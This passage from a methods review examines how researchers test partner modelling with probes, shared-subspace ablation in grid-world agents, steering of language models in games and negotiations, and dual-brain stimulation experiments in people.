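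The models in these experiments read about Noor and Anna but don't interact with them as partners. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, whose team includes all three researchers from the first belief study, make this criticism themselves. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) comes a little closer to the chaser's situation by showing a multimodal model videos of characters in a two-dimensional grid. Many of the model's attention heads carried information about a character's belief, but the model still only watched the characters.

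### Opponents in games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes to read hidden properties of games from language models' activity just before the models acted. In one experiment, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent that picked its own actions with fixed probabilities. Other experiments used a poker game with hidden cards and a word game in which one player secretly lacks the password. The researchers also asked the models about the hidden properties directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons.

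The study includes the baseline that the Overcooked experiment lacked, which is a set of linear probes trained on the raw observations. These predicted the opponent's action probabilities nearly as well as probes trained on hidden activity, since counting past actions is enough, as in the toy case. But they stayed near chance at identifying which of two described types the opponent belonged to. That requires comparing the opponent's actions with the descriptions in the prompt, which a linear probe cannot do by itself, so the models must have done some of the comparison.

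The larger models' estimates were more than 75 per cent accurate when each type had one fixed strategy, but less than 65 per cent accurate when each type had two strategies for two kinds of round. The models also updated too little in later rounds. By Bayes' rule, a bold move should raise the log odds of a bold opponent by log 4 whether it comes in round 2 or round 12. In the repeated games, however, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones fell to less than half its initial value by round 10.

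Steering a model towards a different estimate of its opponent's strategy moved its actions in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, where chance would give 50. The estimate therefore affects behaviour, but weakly. The researchers also calculated that if a model always chose the best response to the strategy that the probe decoded, its expected payoff would rise in about 95 per cent of games.

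Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models fail to act on accurate beliefs. The payoff calculation doesn't quite establish this, because it uses the opponent's action probabilities, the one property that simple counting recovers almost as well. It may show only that a player who counted the opponent's moves would do better than the model. In the hardest version of the type experiment, the larger models chose the best action most often, even though probes could barely read the opponent's type. The researchers suggest that the models may have responded directly to past moves and payoffs without representing the type.

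*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) searches more broadly, by listing the concepts that appear most often in a model's layers as it reasons about repeated games. Across 250 games against five kinds of opponent, five of the seven groups of concepts followed much the same course whoever the opponent was, so most of what the method detected was about the game. The other two groups, exploitation and punishment, varied with the opponent, but they may only reflect its visible moves. Exploitation, for example, appeared least often against an opponent that always defected, when both players were defecting and neither could exploit the other.

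### Probes and shared subspaces on the same questions

A probe and a shared subspace can fail on different partner models because fitting a probe requires a label for the partner's hidden property, while finding a shared subspace requires a recording of the partner's activity.

| Question | Probe of one agent | Shared subspace of two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Does the researcher have to name the property? | Yes, and label examples of it | No |
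| Can the method find an estimate that stays fixed during an interaction? | Yes, if the property differs between interactions | Only if the researcher pools interactions and the partner's activity also reflects the property |
| What could be mistaken for a partner model? | Stored observations from which the probe infers the property | Common input or coordinated behaviour |
| What could a negative result miss? | A property that nobody thought to label, or one that the agent computes only when needed | A property that leaves no trace in the partner's own activity |

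The Overcooked partners illustrate the last entry in the table. Their networks had no memory, and the researchers imposed the waiting times from outside, so a slow partner's activity need not represent its slowness. Even if the other agent estimated that slowness perfectly, the estimate would have little to match in the partner's activity, apart from indirect effects such as how often the partner's surroundings change. But with an unfamiliar pair of agents, a shared subspace might reveal that they jointly track something no researcher had listed, which a probe could find only by luck.

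Researchers could combine the methods by testing which parts of the chaser's activity can be used to predict the partner's hidden property. They would find the shared directions in one set of episodes. In other episodes, they would split the chaser's activity X into a shared part, XPPᵀ, and a unique part, X(I − PPᵀ), where the columns of P are the shared directions. They would then train a separate probe on each part and test both probes with new explorers.

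If researchers can decode the explorer's boldness only from the shared part, the chaser's estimate may match something that the explorer represents about itself. But a bold explorer also stays closer to the chaser, so a shared signal for distance could reveal its type. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare explorers of different types at moments when both agents were in the same positions. This is a stricter test than decoding approach and escape, as in the original grid-world study. If they can decode the type only from the unique part, the chaser has information that they would have missed by analyzing only shared activity.

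Probes may well be able to read the type from both the shared and the unique parts of the chaser's activity. Suppose the chaser's estimate lies along a unit vector equal to 0.6 times a shared direction plus 0.8 times a unique one. The shared part then contains 36 per cent of the estimate's variance and the unique part 64 per cent. With little noise, a probe on either part would be almost perfectly accurate, so the probes' accuracy would not reveal this split.

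The comparison also unfairly favors the unique part, because it contains far more directions. If the chaser has four shared directions out of 256, researchers should compare them with many random sets of four unique directions that have similar variance. They should also report whether they subtracted each episode's average before finding the shared directions, since doing so can shift an estimate that stays fixed throughout an episode from the shared part to the unique part.

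Neither probe would show that the chaser uses the information the researchers can decode. To test this, they would have to remove the decoded direction from the shared part and from the unique part in turn, and see which removal makes the chaser treat a bold explorer like a timid one.

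## What happens when shared activity is removed or driven

Researchers cannot prove from recordings alone that shared activity has any effect, so they also change the activity and see whether behaviour changes. In an artificial agent, they can remove chosen directions from the network's activity, which is called ablation. In people, they can use weak electric currents or flickering lights to push two brains towards the same rhythm.

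Experiments that remove or drive shared activity can address two questions. The first is whether an agent needs the activity along its shared directions. The chaser, for example, may need it simply because it encodes the explorer's position. The second is whether the match between the agents matters in itself, so that the same activity would be less useful if nothing in the partner varied with it.

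For agents in the grid world, no experiment is needed to show that the match between their activity has no effect of its own. If a researcher replaced the explorer's network with a program that made the same move as the network in every situation but stored unrelated numbers while choosing it, the match would disappear, but the chaser would receive the same inputs and the game would unfold in the same way. The same is true of two language models that exchange only text. Shared activity may point to signals that both agents use, but each signal acts only within one agent.

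Brains also influence each other only through bodies and senses, but their relative timing may still matter if aligned rhythms help information pass between people. An experiment can test this by changing the timing between two brains while keeping the stimulation each one receives the same.

### Deleting the shared directions from a chaser

Zhang, Phi and colleagues tested whether the chaser needs its shared directions:

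1. They joined the recordings from all of a pair's episodes and used PLSC to find the top ten pairs of directions.
2. They let the pair play 100 new episodes of 100 steps. At every step, they subtracted the part of the chaser's activity that lay along its ten directions.
3. They computed the chaser's action from what remained.
4. They measured the number of collisions, the percentage of time the chaser kept the explorer in view and the average distance between the agents.

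Normally, the chaser's scores for its four possible moves are

a = Wh + b

where h is its hidden activity and W holds the output weights. If the columns of P are the ten shared directions, the scores after the ablation are

a′ = W(I − PPᵀ)h + b

Removing the ten shared directions significantly reduced collisions and time in view compared with the intact pairs, and the distance between the agents grew. As a control, the researchers took the activity outside the shared directions and shifted each unit in time by a different amount, which destroyed the relations between units. The 25 directions of greatest variance in the resulting activity accounted for about as much variance as the ten shared directions, but removing them did not significantly reduce chasing. The loss of that amount of activity therefore does not by itself explain the impairment.

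Zhang, Phi and colleagues conclude that the components underlying the shared subspace are crucial to the emergence of social interaction. The agents had already finished training, so the experiment can show what a trained chaser needs but not how chasing emerged. It also doesn't establish what the chaser lost. The researchers had found that the explorer's behaviour was more strongly represented in the top shared dimension than in the chaser's activity as a whole. If the shared directions also carry the explorer's position, deleting them removes some of the chaser's information about where the explorer is. A chaser that only heads for the explorer's current position would then collide less, lose sight of the explorer more often and stay farther away. A chaser with a partner model would probably do the same, so the results don't distinguish between the two.

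The ablation may also have damaged the chaser's information about its own position. The agents are close together during a chase, so their positions correlate. PLSC can therefore match the chaser's signal for its own tile with the explorer's signal for its own tile. Without that signal, the chaser might bump into walls or retrace its steps. Counting the new tiles it visits would help detect such general damage, but the three measures reported after the ablation all concern the partner. The researchers also removed ten directions from every chaser, and some of these may not have passed the test for sharing.

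The control avoided all these problems because it left the shared directions intact. The control chaser kept whatever information they carried about either agent's position, and probably most of its other information too. Removing 25 random directions from the 246 outside the shared subspace would remove, on average, 25/246, or about 10 per cent, of any signal's contribution to the action scores there. The control chaser would have kept about 90 per cent of each such signal, while the ablated chaser lost all ten shared directions. The researchers matched the two procedures for variance, but not for how much the removed activity mattered to the task.

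### Fairer comparisons

A better control would remove unshared directions that affect the chaser's moves as much as the shared ones do. Removing a set of directions R subtracts WRRᵀh from the action scores. A researcher could choose R outside the shared subspace so that WRRᵀh varies as much as WPPᵀh does. If removing R hurt chasing as much as removing the shared directions, the harm would not depend on the directions being shared.

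The original game may not have enough directions that are important to the chaser but have no direct counterpart in the explorer, since almost everything that guides a chase also affects the explorer. A researcher could add a food tile that only the chaser can see and that gives it a reward. The directions that encode the food's location would meet both conditions. Removing them should impair feeding, while removing the shared directions should impair chasing.

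It also helps to compare the ablated chaser with an intact one whose input for the explorer's position is always blank. If the ablated chaser plays no worse and makes similar mistakes, the loss of that input is enough to explain the result.

At best, these controls would show functional partner encoding, not partner modelling. Jiang and colleagues showed such encoding by silencing units that tracked two agents' distances from their ports. To test for modelling, a researcher would have to remove an estimate of something hidden and leave the visible information in place.

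A researcher could do this with the bold and timid explorers by training a chaser with both types, then looking for a direction in its activity that separates them when the agents' positions are the same. With this direction removed, the chaser should follow a visible explorer as well as before, but should no longer wait at the next new tile for a bold one. Adding the direction should make it wait for a timid explorer too. Based on the earlier toy case, a push equivalent to two bold moves should keep it waiting until two escapes cancel the effect. A reaction to the current positions would not produce this pattern.

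### Driving two human brains at once

Researchers can try to impose a rhythm on a human brain, although they cannot delete a shared subspace from it. Transcranial alternating current stimulation passes a weak oscillating current between electrodes on the scalp, which may shift the brain's own rhythms towards the current's frequency. With two people, the experimenter can also set the relative timing of the currents. In-phase currents peak together, while anti-phase currents peak half a cycle apart. Each brain receives the same current in both conditions, so comparing them tests the effect of relative timing. A comparison with sham stimulation, in which the current soon fades out, does not isolate timing because the current each brain receives also differs.

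The clearest positive result comes from *Interpersonal synchrony enhanced through 20 Hz phase-coupled dual brain stimulation*. Pairs of people tapped their fingers while receiving 20 Hz currents over the left motor cortex. Their taps were better synchronized when the two currents were in phase than when they were anti-phase. According to a review, *Interpersonal neural synchrony and mental disorders*, the effect was largest for the first taps after a preparatory period. It did not appear at 10 Hz or at 2 Hz, the tapping frequency.

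Pan, Novembre and colleagues (2020) studied a more natural task in *Dual brain stimulation enhances interpersonal learning through spontaneous movement synchrony*. Four music instructors each taught songs to six learners, making 24 pairs. Half the pairs received currents at 6 cycles per second over the left inferior frontal cortex, and the other half received them at 10 cycles per second. Every pair learned one song with in-phase currents, one with anti-phase currents and one with sham stimulation. The learners then sang alone, and six musically trained raters who did not know the study's purpose scored the recordings from 1 to 7.

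Intonation scores averaged 4.17 with in-phase currents at 6 cycles per second, compared with 3.46 after sham stimulation. The stimulation had no significant effect on melody, rhythm, lyrics, emotion or overall performance. Pan and colleagues had predicted the effect on intonation, which makes it less likely to be a chance result among six ratings. But the tests they report for 6 cycles per second compare in-phase and anti-phase stimulation only with sham, not with each other. Only in-phase stimulation differed significantly from sham, which is weak evidence that relative timing made the difference.

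The stimulation also changed how the pairs moved. A measure of synchrony between their body movements was 0.22 with in-phase currents at 6 cycles per second, 0.17 with anti-phase currents and 0.15 with sham stimulation. Movement synchrony statistically accounted for part of the effect on learning. The learners may therefore have benefited from moving together, perhaps because it made the lesson more engaging, without forming a better estimate of the instructor's hidden state.

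In a larger experiment, stimulation had the opposite effect. Szymanski, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *Hyper-Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation*, asked 38 pairs of women to drum in synchrony. Each pair sat back to back with a wall between them and heard each other's drumbeats through headphones. In sessions a week apart, they received matched currents of 6 cycles per second, mismatched currents of 5 and 7, or sham stimulation. Both kinds of current made drumming less synchronous than sham stimulation did, and matched currents, which the researchers had expected to help, were slightly worse than mismatched ones.

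The pairs improved with practice during sham stimulation but not during real stimulation. People drummed to a metronome no worse under real stimulation than under sham, so the currents did not simply make them clumsy. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the same current may have produced slightly different rhythms in different people, in which case the matched condition did not match the partners' rhythms. The mismatched condition also changed the frequency each person received, so comparing it with the matched condition did not isolate the effect of relative timing.

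Neither Pan and colleagues nor Szymanski and colleagues reported whether the currents had changed the synchrony between the brains, so both results are hard to interpret. Even if the currents had worked perfectly, anti-phase stimulation would not have removed synchrony as many EEG studies measure it, because two rhythms that always stay half a cycle apart still have a phase-locking value of 1. An advantage for in-phase currents would then show that simultaneous peaks matter, not phase locking in general.

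In *A dual-brain therapeutic approach using noninvasive brain stimulation based on two-person neuroscience*, Takeuchi (2024) raises the further problem that people can often feel such currents on the scalp, and recommends stimulating an unrelated brain region as a control. Zheng and Lu (2025) included that control in *Non-invasive dual-brain stimulation facilitates social cooperation through enhancing interpersonal neural synchronization*, a study of 81 pairs who played the Prisoner's Dilemma. They applied a steady current over the right temporoparietal junction, a region that helps people take another person's perspective. Stimulating both players there increased synchrony, and it also increased cooperation compared with sham stimulation. Synchrony did not increase when they stimulated only one player, a control region or neither player.

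Of the human experiments, this one is the most relevant to partner modelling, because a partner's intention to cooperate is hidden. But the current may have acted on each player separately. If it made both players think harder about each other, it could have increased both cooperation and synchrony without synchrony causing cooperation. If the players were also asked to predict each other's choices, more accurate predictions would suggest better modelling. More cooperation without better predictions could just mean that the players had become more generous.

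*Neuroscientists find a teamwork paradox* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Jessica Tan, Jessie Leuk and Wei-Peng Teo in which 33 pairs played Tetris together. One player moved the falling blocks sideways, the other rotated them, and they could not talk. Before two of the three sessions, one player received magnetic pulses intended to raise or lower activity in the right temporoparietal junction. Neither kind of pulse changed the pair's synchrony or performance.

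Because synchrony did not change, the experiment could not test whether changing it would affect teamwork. The null result agrees with Zheng and Lu's finding that stimulating one player was not enough. Pairs with more synchrony in the prefrontal cortex made fewer of the game's complex combination moves. This correlation counts against the assumption that more synchrony means better teamwork, though pairs who found the game difficult may have had to concentrate harder at the same moments.

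### When the stimulation is itself a common input

Rhythms can also enter the brain through the senses. Leiva, Rodriguez and Barraza (2024), in *Interbrain visual entrainment induces increases in dyadic cooperation*, showed flickering stimuli to 12 pairs during a cooperation task. The stimuli flickered at 16 or 40 cycles per second, starting either at the same time for both people or later for one of them. Overall, these pairs cooperated more successfully than 16 other pairs who did the task without flicker. At 16 cycles per second, they did better when the flicker was simultaneous than when it was delayed for one person. Flicker at 40 cycles per second had no effect.

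*Sensory multi-brain stimulation enhances dyadic cooperative behavior* (2025) used stimulation at the same two frequencies and also measured synchrony. Compared with pairs who received no stimulation, stimulated pairs had more synchrony at those frequencies, especially 16 cycles per second, and kept their responses coordinated for longer. The study concludes that synchrony causally drives cooperative success.

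However, the stimulation is a common input, so two strangers who watched the same flicker in separate buildings should also show more synchrony at its frequency. The increase confirms that the stimulation reached both brains, but not that the two people were exchanging more information. Pairs who saw no flicker are also a weak control for cooperation, since a flickering display might make people more alert.

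Leiva and colleagues' comparison of simultaneous and delayed flicker is better because both conditions include the stimulus, but simultaneous flicker could still act as a shared clock. At 16 cycles per second, a flash arrives every 62.5 milliseconds. If people tend to respond just after a flash, simultaneous flashes will bring their responses closer together, regardless of what they know about each other.

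In-phase currents could work in the same way, by giving both people a shared rhythm that neither can hear. At 20 cycles per second, the peaks are 50 milliseconds apart. If each person is slightly more likely to tap near a peak, in-phase currents will pull their taps towards the same moments, and anti-phase currents towards moments 25 milliseconds apart. To test this, researchers could apply the currents to two people who tap at the same tempo but can't see or hear each other. If in-phase currents aligned their taps as much as they align those of interacting pairs, the shared rhythm would be enough to explain the effect.

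Novembre and Iannetti propose a design that would reduce the problem. Each person would receive a different sensory stimulus, chosen to produce a similar rhythm in both brains. They would begin interacting only after the stimuli had stopped, so they would have no shared beat to follow. The time for testing might be short, however. If one brain's rhythm continued at 16 cycles per second and the other's at 16.5, they would go from perfect alignment to opposite phases in one second.

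Animal experiments can target the stimulation more precisely. *Neural Synchrony and Network Dynamics in Social Interaction*, a review that calls the human results inconsistent, reports that imposed synchrony influenced social interaction and social preference in mice. Here too, the imposed rhythm is a common input. If it makes mice seek each other's company, the synchrony between their brains may affect their behaviour, but the mice need not have estimated anything about each other's goals.

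### Changing a language model's estimate of its partner

In language models, researchers can target an estimate more directly by steering the model, or by patching it, which means copying activity from one run into another. Most of the interventions described earlier changed a model's answers about characters in a text or how well the model itself played, not its behaviour towards a partner.

Sobotka and colleagues came closest when they steered models towards a different estimate of an opponent's strategy, which modestly shifted the models' actions in the expected direction. This is evidence that a model's estimate of its opponent can affect how it plays. But a direction in the model's activations that represents "the opponent usually chooses left" may also encode "choose right", if that is how the model normally responds. Steering could then change the action without changing any estimate.

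Reversing the payoffs would show whether steering changes a model's prediction of its opponent's action or only triggers an action of its own. Suppose the model earns points for matching its opponent in one game and for choosing the opposite action in another. If steering makes it predict that the opponent will choose left, it should choose left in the first game and right in the second. If steering only triggers an action, the model would choose the same action in both games.

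A researcher could use patching in the negotiation over the loveseat. They would create two versions of the conversation, identical except that in one the seller mentions early on that it has to move house the next day. Just before the buyer makes an offer, the researcher would copy the buyer's activity from the version that mentions the move into the other. If the offer fell, the copied activity would contain something that affects bargaining. To check that this was an estimate of the seller and not just a tendency to bid low, the researcher could apply the same patch and ask the buyer whether the seller would accept $30. If the activity contained an estimate that the seller was desperate, the patch should make the buyer more likely to say yes.

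The researcher could then copy only the directions that the buyer shares with the seller and, in a separate run, only the directions unique to the buyer. If copying the unique directions alone changed both the offer and the prediction, the buyer would have a usable estimate of the seller that a measure of shared activity had missed.
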